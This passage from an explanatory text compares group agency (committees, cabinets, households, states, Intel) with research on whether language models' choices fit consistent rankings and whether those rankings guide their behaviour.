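Voting on the premises first suits a committee that has to give reasons, but members may disagree about what the premises are. A member who is certain that the candidate shouldn't get the post could treat that as a reason to doubt her teaching. Pettit favours the last option, in which members look at the conflict and revise their votes. Organisations also have to reconcile decisions made at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September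 has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its response is useful evidence of whether it has goals of its own. A party that does should keep its earlier promises or openly withdraw them, whereas a series of unconnected majorities would vote again without regard to them.

### A cabinet that goes round in circles

Preferences cause similar trouble, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. List and Pettit (2004), in a companion paper that is also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compare the discursive dilemma with established results about preferences. Suppose a three-party cabinet has a surplus of 100 million euros to spend, and the parties rank the options like this:

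| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Party 1** | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Debt |
| **Party 2** | Hospitals | Debt | Tax cuts |
| **Party 3** | Debt | Tax cuts | Hospitals |

Parties 1 and 3 prefer tax cuts to hospitals, parties 1 and 2 prefer hospitals to debt, and parties 2 and 3 prefer debt to tax cuts. The majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, although no party's own preferences are cyclic.

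This makes the cabinet vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it starts with a plan for tax cuts, each redraft costs one million euros, and each majority is willing to pay that for the plan it prefers. Parties 2 and 3 vote to switch to debt, parties 1 and 2 then vote to switch to hospitals, and parties 1 and 3 vote to switch back to tax cuts. The cabinet then has its original plan but only 97 million euros, which all three parties consider worse than where they started.

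In practice, a cabinet is more likely to vote on two of the options first, and then between the winner and the third. With these rankings, the option left out of the first vote always wins. A finance minister who sets the order of voting can therefore get any of the three results, and an investigator who saw only the final budget could mistake the minister's preference for the cabinet's.

The absence of cycles doesn't show that a cabinet has a ranking of its own, either. Suppose three parties decide between three options by majority vote, and each party is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others. Only 12 of the 216 (6³) possible combinations produce a cycle, or one in 18, compared with one in four if the cabinet tossed a coin for every pair. Parties that merely outvote one another would therefore usually look coherent.

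### Whose attitudes are they?

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit developed their case that some organisations are agents. To act on its judgments, an organisation has to keep them consistent, and the impossibility result means it can't always do so by taking the members' view on each question separately. The employees who vote on the premises buy the safety device, although none of them thinks they should. To know what the group thinks about the purchase, we have to know what the members think about other questions and how the group combines their answers. Two committees with the same mix of opinions among their members can reach opposite decisions if one votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion.

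Group attitudes still depend on the members. If we know every member's vote on every question and the group's procedure, we can work out what the group will decide. But List and Pettit argue that the group's view of a proposition isn't a simple function of its members' views of *that* proposition.

Peter French had already argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company's structure allows it to act for its own reasons. A company has a chart of who reports to whom and who may decide what, and it has rules, usually contained in its policies, for recognising a decision as the company's. One director may vote to enter a market in the hope of promotion, and another to please the chairman. But if the directors follow the procedure and the decision carries out company policy, French holds that the company acted for its own reasons. He wanted to show that companies can be morally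 responsible, which goes beyond showing that they are agents.

John Danley objected that companies often don't make decisions in the way their organisation charts describe. This limits how French's argument can be used but doesn't refute it. If the chart gives a decision to the board but the outcome always follows the finance director's wishes, the investigator should describe the structure that actually operates. The goal may then turn out to be the finance director's rather than the company's.

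### The case for doing without group goals

On the sceptical view, "the committee wants" is shorthand for what its members want. Moen argues for this view on the grounds that members don't have to vote sincerely. Suppose the committee votes on the premises first, and Ben and Cleo care mainly about keeping the candidate out. Ben thinks she is a good researcher but votes no on P, and Cleo thinks she is a good teacher but votes no on Q. Both premises now fail by two votes to one, so the candidate is rejected, as she would have been in a direct vote on the post.

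Now suppose Ben and Cleo care mainly that the committee records the right views about her research and teaching. If the vote on the post takes priority, they will both vote yes on it, because otherwise the committee might have to reject one of the premises. She gets the post, as she would if they voted sincerely on the premises first. In both versions, what the members care about determines the result, and the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own makes no difference. Moen adds that no voting procedure can guarantee sincerity, and that discussion followed by a second vote just gives members another chance to bargain.

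Moen's argument works best for small groups whose members know how the others will vote, as his examples assume. It also applies only if members care more about some questions than others. In a large organisation with many separate departments, the official who votes on one question may never learn what depends on it.

Even when members vote strategically, the group can be consistent, and "this committee wants to keep standards high" might predict its decisions well. A simpler pattern at the level of the group can be real even if each member can be predicted in detail, which is also the reply to Nozick's Martians. But Moen has a good answer for cases like the tenure vote. When Ben and Cleo misreport their beliefs, the committee's official view is that the candidate is a poor researcher and a poor teacher, although two of its three members disagree on each point. Anyone who assumes that the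 committee believes what its evidence supports will misunderstand it.

A later decision could show which description is better. Suppose the committee must decide whether the same academic deserves a research prize that depends only on P. If the committee really had adopted the view that she is a poor researcher, it should refuse. If Ada and Ben vote according to their own beliefs, she gets the prize, and the description in terms of members is better. The description in terms of the group is better if the committee refuses because it treats its own record as binding, and still does so after all three members have been replaced.

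### One chooser or two?

Economists have asked a similar question about households. The *unitary* model treats a couple as one shopper with one ranking, so the couple's purchases should satisfy GARP. The *collective* model treats them as two people with their own rankings, who divide the budget so that neither could gain without the other losing. Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen developed revealed-preference tests for the collective model in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (2007) and later papers.

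The shopper who bought 2 loaves and 4 cheeses in one week, then 4 loaves and 2 cheeses after the prices were reversed, failed GARP. If the shopper is a couple, one of whom eats only bread and the other only cheese, each partner's choices are consistent. The cheese-eater got 8 of the 10 coins in week 1 and the bread-eater got 2, and these shares were reversed in week 2. The couple's combined choices were inconsistent because the partners' influence over the budget had changed.

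Such explanations are too easy to find when there is little data. With only two goods, we can always say that one partner wants the first and the other wants the second, whatever the couple buys. With only two weeks, we can say that one partner decided everything in week 1 and the other in week 2. Cherchye and colleagues show that purchases can't contradict the general collective model unless there are at least three goods and three observations. Allowing two rankings also makes it easier for random purchases to pass the test.

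When Cherchye and colleagues applied these tests to couples in a Russian household survey, the collective model fit purchases that the unitary model did not. When only the collective model fits, we have reason to attribute the preferences to the partners rather than to the household. The same approach could in principle work for a cabinet, with parties in place of partners, but a cabinet has too few budgets and no list of prices.

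### Is a state a person?

Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, argues that states really are purposive actors, and that scholars should mean it literally when they say that France wanted security or that China fears encirclement. Most scholars who talk this way would say that they don't. Wendt doesn't think states can be conscious if the world is purely physical. He also distinguishes being a person in this psychological sense from being a legal or a moral person. A state can lack recognition from other states and still be able to act, as Taiwan does, while a recognised state may be barely able to act, as Somalia was at that time.

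Wendt's main reason is that theories which treat states as persons help us make sense of world politics. If states had no goals, he argues, it would be a miracle that these theories worked so well. But describing something as having goals can be useful even when it has none, as it was for the viewers of Heider and Simmel's triangles. The theories' success is evidence that states have goals only if descriptions that leave goals out work less well. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, also doubts that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes.

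The best-known comparison of such descriptions concerns the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet government withdrew the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the blockade in three ways.

| Model | Why the United States chose a blockade | What we should expect if the model is right |
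|---|---|---|
| Rational policy | It put pressure on the Soviet Union with less risk than an air strike | Other leaders with the same aims and information would have chosen it too |
| Organisational process | The armed forces could offer only what they had plans and routines for | Actions follow routine even when this works against the government's aim |
| Bureaucratic politics | Advisers with different interests bargained until a coalition for the blockade won | Different advisers, or the same ones in different jobs, would have produced another choice |

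Allison compares the investigator to somebody who watches a game of chess on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The moves might come from one player who is trying to win, which is the natural assumption, from several organisations that each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who bargain over every move. If a rook keeps guarding one corner and the side loses a knight as a result, the player who controls the rook may have a goal that the side as a whole doesn't share.

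The Soviet decision to send missiles to Cuba gives some support to the rational policy model. Allison reports that the analysts Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush considered whether the Soviet Union was trying to defend Cuba. A few medium-range missiles would have been enough for that, but it also sent longer-range ones, which were more expensive and easier to spot. Horelick and Rush concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons, an aim that better explains its choice of missiles.

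The way Soviet units built the missile sites fits a routine better than a strategy. We would expect a government that wanted to surprise its opponent to hide the sites carefully. The builders left them largely uncamouflaged and laid them out in patterns that American analysts knew from the Soviet Union, as units following their usual instructions would have done.

On the American side, Allison points to the air strike that Kennedy considered and rejected. The Air Force couldn't promise to destroy all the missiles. It had planned a much larger attack for a different purpose, and it treated the missiles as mobile, although moving them took days. In the rational policy model, the Air Force's estimate is one of the facts Kennedy had to weigh. The organisational model explains why he was given that estimate. To test the bureaucratic model, we would need to know whether Kennedy would still have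 chosen the blockade without the advisers who argued for it, such as his brother Robert and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. We can't learn that from the recordings of their meetings, which only show who argued for what.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the models' internal logic and concluded that all three need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book doesn't explain the crisis. The main difficulty in testing for goals is that the models can predict the same behaviour. A navy may have a routine for blockades precisely because blockades serve the state's aims, just as a rat's habit may have begun as a way to get food. Evidence can separate the models only where the routine, the advisers' interests and the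 state's supposed goal would lead to different actions, which is why the uncamouflaged sites are valuable evidence.

### Do states decide rationally?

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato defend the view that states are rational actors. They count a state's decision as rational if its leaders rely on credible theories of how the world works and reach the decision through open deliberation. They don't require states to maximise expected utility, because leaders rarely know the probabilities. They find that most of the decisions they examined met their standard, including Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, but that the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 did not.

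Brian Rathbun had taken a less flattering view in *Reasoning of State* (2019), using psychological research to argue that leaders differ greatly in how objectively and carefully they think, and that cool calculators such as Bismarck are unusual. Mearsheimer and Rosato's standard is also rather easy to meet. International relations scholars have produced many credible but conflicting theories, so a state could justify opposite policies and count as rational either way.

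An advantage of their standard is that a bad result doesn't automatically count against a state's rationality. But the standard concerns how leaders reach a decision, and a state can deliberate carefully each time while pursuing a different goal under every government. Evidence of deliberation therefore helps to show that a goal guided one decision, but not that the goal was the state's rather than the government's.

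### What votes at the United Nations reveal

The United Nations General Assembly seems to offer a long record of comparable choices, which the missile crisis lacks. Nearly every state votes there on dozens of resolutions a year. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), by Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, uses these votes to give each state a position on a line. It assumes that a state is more likely to support a resolution the closer the result is to the state's own position. This model resembles the noisy utilities fitted to a mouse's choices between foods.

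The resolutions that states vote on change from year to year. Suppose two states always agree about disarmament and always disagree about the Middle East. In a year with eight votes on disarmament and two on the Middle East, they agree 80 per cent of the time. In a year with five of each, they agree 50 per cent of the time. Their positions seem to have diverged, although neither state has changed its position on either issue. For fixed points of comparison, Bailey and colleagues therefore used resolutions that return each year in nearly the same words.

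A state can change its vote on the same resolution without changing what it wants to happen. Most UN General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so a government can support disarmament there and order new weapons at home. It may also be voting to please an ally. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while it held a temporary seat on the Council, which suggests that the United States was paying for votes. If a state was paid for its vote, the vote shows only that the state preferred voting that way and receiving the money to doing neither.

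UN votes are therefore good evidence of governments' public positions and of which states tend to side with one another, but poor evidence of what a state would give up to get an outcome. Budgets, troops and treaties are better evidence of that.

### Applying the hypothesis sheet to Intel

The chip-maker Intel began in 1968 as a memory company. In 1985, after Japanese competitors had driven down prices, its leaders decided to leave the market for its main memory product and concentrate on microprocessors. Robert Burgelman reconstructed the decision in *Fading Memories* (1994), and Andrew Grove, Intel's president at the time, described it in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996). We can fill in the earlier hypothesis sheet for this decision.

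| | Intel's exit from memory chips |
|---|---|
| **System** | The company, acting through its managers and planners, without shareholders or customers |
| **Actions** | Allocating factory capacity, paying for research, dropping products |
| **Outcome pursued** | The highest profit |
| **Competing outcome** | Remaining a leading maker of memory chips |
| **Assumed knowledge and ability** | Planners know what each product earns, and top managers know prices and market shares |
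| **Rule without a goal** | Give factory capacity to whichever product earns most per wafer of silicon |
| **Evidence against** | Memory earns far less than microprocessors for years and still gets a large share of resources |
| **Range** | The choice between memory and microprocessors, up to 1985 |

Burgelman found that production planners followed the rule in the table. As memory prices fell, this led them to move factory capacity to microprocessors well before top managers had decided on such a shift. The managers still thought of Intel as a memory company and kept paying for memory research. Grove recalls that he finally asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out, and Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories.

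Intel's record until 1985 fits a planning rule and a conflicting goal among top managers better than it fits any single goal of the company. The goal of staying a leading memory maker explains only the research, and the goal of profit explains only the factories. The decision to leave the memory business is better evidence that Intel pursued profit, because the planners' rule applied only to factory capacity and couldn't have ended the research.

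It is still only one decision, and it might reflect what Moore and Grove wanted. To attribute the goal to Intel, an investigator would have to write down how quickly a company that wanted profit should drop a failing product, and then check that prediction against other products whose earnings collapsed after both men had left.

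## What language models choose and whether it guides what they do

Researchers can give a language model thousands of choices in a day and repeat each one with different wording, whereas Intel left the memory business only once. They have used such repeated choices to test whether a model's answers fit a single ranking of the options, and whether that ranking affects what the model does when it isn't answering the questions.

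In an early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. The model scored high on Afriat's efficiency index, above 0.99, but a program that always splits its money equally would also score above 0.99. GPT-3.5's scores also depended on how the researchers worded the choices.

### A ranking built from forced choices

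Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, telling it to answer with the letter only. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, repeatedly selecting the pairs likely to be most informative.

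They then fitted noisy utilities. The formula used earlier for the mouse's foods treats all options as equally noisy, whereas this one gives each outcome *x* its own average utility μₓ and its own variance σₓ²:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a cleaner river has an average utility of 1 and a pet parrot 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model then picks the river with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. Free public transport might have an average of 2, but a variance of 8.5 because the model's answers about it vary a lot. The model then picks it over the river with probability Φ(1/3) = 0.63, although the difference in average utility is again 1.

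The larger the model, the better one set of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with a quarter for a random chooser. The value larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models, some of them unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

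The good fit also holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted separate utilities for outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Across these 28 fits, the utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and never less than 88.9 per cent. Many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so the rule "choose the larger number" might predict many of the choices. That rule can't explain the choices between policies, where the average was still 92.1 per cent.

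### Forcing a choice where there may be no preference

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested how much forced choices hide models' neutrality by letting 24 models also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The study covered 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The researchers identified a model's *stated* preferences by asking which of two values it put first. They identified its *revealed* preferences by giving it 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between two actions, then working out which values its choices favoured.

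When the models could decline to rank two values, each declined in at least 48 per cent of cases, and at least one declined every time. The sixteen values form 120 pairs, so the model that declined least often ranked only about 62 of them. A test that forced a choice would have recorded a preference for all 120.

The option to decline also changed how well stated and revealed preferences agreed. Mahajan and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), with 0 meaning the rankings were unrelated. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, agreement was about 0.2 when it had to choose both in ranking values and in the dilemmas. Agreement rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them. The researchers left neutral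 answers out of the rankings. This removed noise from weak stated preferences, but some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank 16 values.

A reported gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes may therefore come largely from the format of the questions. But a model that answers neutrally may still have a preference. "It depends" is a sensible reply when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, and developers may have trained their models to answer cautiously. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away.

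When a model must choose between options but prefers neither, the position or label of an option often determines its answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Some questions offered the same investment twice, as A and as B. A model without bias would pick each letter half the time and score 1, and a model that always picked the same letter would score 0. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, meaning they gave their favoured letter an average probability above 95 per cent.

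The same models' choices were mostly consistent when the investments differed. Whenever one investment had a higher return and less risk, all 12 models preferred it. Cycles were rare once the researchers had averaged over both orders. Eleven models ranked at least 95.7 per cent of the tested triples consistently, and Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked 85.7 per cent. (The text gives 95.7 as the lowest figure, but the table of results includes Haiku's.) These scores come from asking every question in both orders, whereas someone who uses a model for advice will usually ask once.

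Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk with a single number β, using the utility function

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. Every model had a positive β, so all of them avoided risk, but to different degrees. Consider a safe investment with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 35. The safe one is better if β is above 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. The smaller Qwen 3 model had a β of 0.0031, so it should take the risky investment, while Ministral 3, with 0.0114, should take the safe one. The researchers could also train a Llama model to have a β of their choosing. These attitudes to risk are preferences in the sense that they predict choices, but a developer can replace them.

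### Adding a useless option and improving a good one

If a model assigns a fixed utility to each investment, adding a third that is worse than both of the others shouldn't change the odds of it choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster found that the odds changed for every model. They scored the change as 2/(1 + *e*^|*D*|), where *D* is the change in the logarithm of the odds. The score is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. GPT-4o scored 0.30, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 5.6. Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.12, a factor of about 15. If the odds start at 100 to 1, a fall by a factor of 5.6 leaves them at about 18 to 1, and the model will still nearly always pick the same investment. The third investment matters mainly when the other two are almost equally good.

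A real improvement to an outcome, on the other hand, should affect a model's choices. If a model prefers a treaty that protects whales to a new concert hall, it should also prefer a treaty that protects them better to the concert hall. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder has the original outcome in the middle, three weaker versions below it and three stronger ones above. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, in 16 model configurations. Against any one statement, each step should win at least as often as the step below it.

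On average, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The models could rank the steps correctly, picking the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time when choosing between two steps of the same ladder. But they failed to carry this ordering over to comparisons with other things.

The test is strict, because a single small dip fails the whole curve. Most curves came close to rising throughout. If the seven results came in random order without ties, only one curve in 5,040 would pass. To judge how bad 59.5 per cent is, we would need to know how often a simulated chooser with one ranking and a realistic amount of noise would pass. Even so, a ranking that predicts choices among the original 500 outcomes clearly doesn't extend reliably to modified versions of them.

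Size didn't explain which models passed. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3 per cent of curves and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on 54.1 per cent. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. This is true of the GPT-5.4 models, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed on 89 per cent of curves about life and species, 43 per cent of those about religion and 39 per cent of those about personal freedom.

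### One ranking with noise, or several rankings

People disagree about religion and freedom, and models learn from what people write. A model might therefore have absorbed several rankings, each consistent, and use different ones on different occasions. This could produce cycles, as in the three-party cabinet. If a model used each party's ranking a third of the time, it would pick tax cuts over hospitals two-thirds of the time, and likewise hospitals over debt and debt over tax cuts.

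In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven models with published weights. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, American cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). Each pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders.

The researchers first tested a simpler explanation, that each model has a single ranking and noise makes its choices vary. Suppose a model usually chooses A over B and B over C. If the same kind of noise affects every item, the model must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations of this condition were too large to be due to chance. They remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. In the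 car dilemmas, GPT-OSS-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

This rules out less than Chawla and colleagues suggest, because *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. In the example above, free public transport beats the river with probability 0.63, and the river beats the parrot with probability 0.84. The formula gives public transport a probability of Φ(2/3) = 0.75 against the parrot. That is below 0.84, so it violates the condition even though all three choices come from one ranking. But unequal noise can't produce a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete, so such cycles are better evidence against a single ranking.

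The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and used it to predict choices between pairs they had left out. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture did as well as a single ranking or better, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 needed only one for the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. (The method is reliable only up to about four.)

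A model may use several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 also seemed to use about three rankings of cities by population, although only one ranking can be correct. Two of them put Denver third in the country, and the one it used most put Denver 41st among the 50 cities. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. On moral questions, too, a second ranking might come from misreading certain cases rather than from a different set of values.

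A third possibility is that the model has no ranking beforehand and makes up an answer when asked, much as people do according to the constructed-preference view.

| Explanation | What would favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking with noise | Violations disappear as questions are repeated in both orders, and the ranking predicts choices between modified options | Good for investments, weak for religion and personal freedom |
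| Several rankings, called up by context | Some cue, such as the model's written reasoning, shows which ranking is in use, and choices with the same cue are consistent | Mixtures often predict better, but no cue yet identifies the rankings |
| Answers made up on the spot | Answers in one format don't predict answers in another, and the model declines when it can | Many neutral answers, and choices between identical options that follow the label |

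The best explanation probably depends on the subject. Where one option is plainly better, as with higher returns at lower risk, a single ranking with a bias towards one label is enough to explain a model's choices. It isn't enough on contested moral questions, and there isn't yet the evidence to decide between the other two explanations. To test them, researchers could sort a model's answers by the reasons it writes down, fit a ranking to each group, and check whether those rankings predict its choices between new options.

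### Guesses about what a user wants

Companies also use language models to predict what their customers would choose. These predictions are about the customers' preferences, so errors in them aren't evidence about the model's own preferences.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a user likes in flights, apartments or hotels. They asked the models for the most the user would pay for each item, and how much the price of one item would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

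Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for one that costs $350. The first flight is worth $100 more than it costs and the second $150 more, so the second could go up by $50 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model answers $120 when asked directly how much the price could rise, no single set of values fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues found large conflicts of this kind, especially between the two types of question. They averaged repeated answers, so random variation doesn't explain the conflicts. A program that relies on these estimates could therefore recommend a different flight depending on which question it asked.

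### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

People usually make some effort to get what they want. To test whether language models do the same, Zhou and Ackerman told each of their seven models that it was taking part in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. They paired prompts that differed only in the outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

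The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Three other models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of entries in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided. The researchers ran three further comparisons to make sure the tasks and judges could detect a difference in quality.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of decided pairs won by the first | 95% interval |
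|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' own rankings made no detectable difference. The highly ranked outcome didn't reliably win in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea to do well did in 25. The plea also lengthened the reports on technical failures by 66 words on average, while the highly ranked outcome added fewer than two.

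Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The plea improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. The outcomes weren't too similar either, because larger differences in utility had no effect, and the models did no better work when they could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help. A small effect is still possible, since the interval extends to 53.6 per cent.

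The quality of the writing failed the desire criterion used for rats, because it didn't depend on how much the model "valued" the result. But a conscientious translator has preferences and still works as carefully for clients she dislikes as for those she likes. She might do worse work for a client who planned to hurt somebody, as the models did for harmful causes. To detect her preferences, we would have to make her choose, for example by giving her two jobs and only enough time to do one well. The same test would work for a language model with a fixed limit on how much it could write.

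The models might also have treated the sponsor as fictional. That can't be the whole explanation, since the harmful causes were just as fictional and still affected the writing. But text about harm may trigger caution the models learned in training, whether or not anything is at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the kind of preference found in *Utility Engineering* isn't necessarily a safety concern. They are right that choosing one group's lives over another's in a questionnaire is poor evidence that a model would work towards that outcome. But a preference can still do harm when somebody asks a model to pick investments or divide up aid, because the model then acts on the preference just by choosing.

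### Where preferences do carry over

Some evidence suggests that models' preferences carry over to their advice. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused. Preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models did other tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking holds when the question format changes, but no painting was at risk, so it does not show that a model would act to save one.

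Games offer a better test, because a model has to give up one thing to get another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses three. In the first, players decide how much to pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone. In the second, the group risks a loss unless its members contribute enough in total. In the third, players draw on a common resource that can run out if they overuse it. In all three, a player may care about its own earnings, the other players' earnings, inequality and the environment.

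The researchers estimated together how much weight a model gave to each of these goals and how its play fell short of the best way to pursue them. For example, a model might look only one round ahead, repeat its last move or sometimes act at random. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so Abels and colleagues assume in advance which kinds of mistake are possible.

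Estimates from one game helped predict what the models did in the other two. Estimates from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks covering the same four concerns did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. An investigator who wants to know how a model will act when its aims conflict should therefore watch it in another such conflict rather than ask about each aim separately.

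The preferences in these games may not have been the models' own. The researchers told the models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities, and a model that follows the same instructions in every game will behave similarly in all of them. Running the games again without the characters would show whether any stable preferences remain.

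## Telling a pursued goal from an imitated one

A language model's training text contains many descriptions of people pursuing goals. Programmers explain how they plan to fix a bug, and negotiators describe the terms they want. A model that learns to continue such text well will write as if it has goals, whether or not it does.

Words that are equally probable with and without a goal are no evidence of one, as with the mouse's left turns. If a model that is trying to produce working programs and a model that only continues text as programmers do would write "I'm determined to fix this" equally often, the sentence doesn't help tell them apart. Nor do actions that programmers routinely take, such as rerunning the checks after a change.

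Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if people produced the kind of text that language models do, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative answers, and asks whether the same is true of models. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues for treating models as having beliefs and desires because their output is in practice indistinguishable from people's. But training on human text aims to produce similar output, so the similarity can't show that the output has similar causes.

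### Simulators, roles and authors

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern what a person does next but don't share the person's goals. In the same way, janus argued, a model trained only to predict text can produce characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. A model writing a story about a chess match has to supply moves for both players and doesn't need to favour either.

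In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds prefer to say that a chatbot plays a part, and add that it needn't settle on one. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object before answering. A chatbot may claim to have done so, but if the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. An investigator can test for goals in the same way. If a character hints at a secret plan, we can generate the revelation thirty times. Thirty different plans would suggest that the hint had no particular plan behind it.

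In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas explains why a text predictor would represent goals. People's beliefs and goals affect what they write, so a model can predict a text better by inferring them. Suppose one restaurant review in ten comes from a friend of the owner who wants to fill tables. Of the friends' reviews, 60 per cent open with "best meal of my life", compared with 10 per cent of the others. After that opening, the chance that a friend is writing is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. If 90 per cent of these friends and 20 per cent of the other reviewers go on to urge readers to book, the model should expect that ending with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. To make this prediction, the model has to represent the friend's goal of filling tables, but it doesn't need to have that goal itself.

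### Inherited words and new names

Another account treats a model as a way of passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) calls this view *bibliotechnism*. It holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their text gets its meaning from human text.

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending it. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because the copy has the right causal link to something a person wrote. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A program that swaps names might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the words come from human text and the program preserves the sentence's structure. The same sentence would mean nothing if the wind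 happened to form it in sand.

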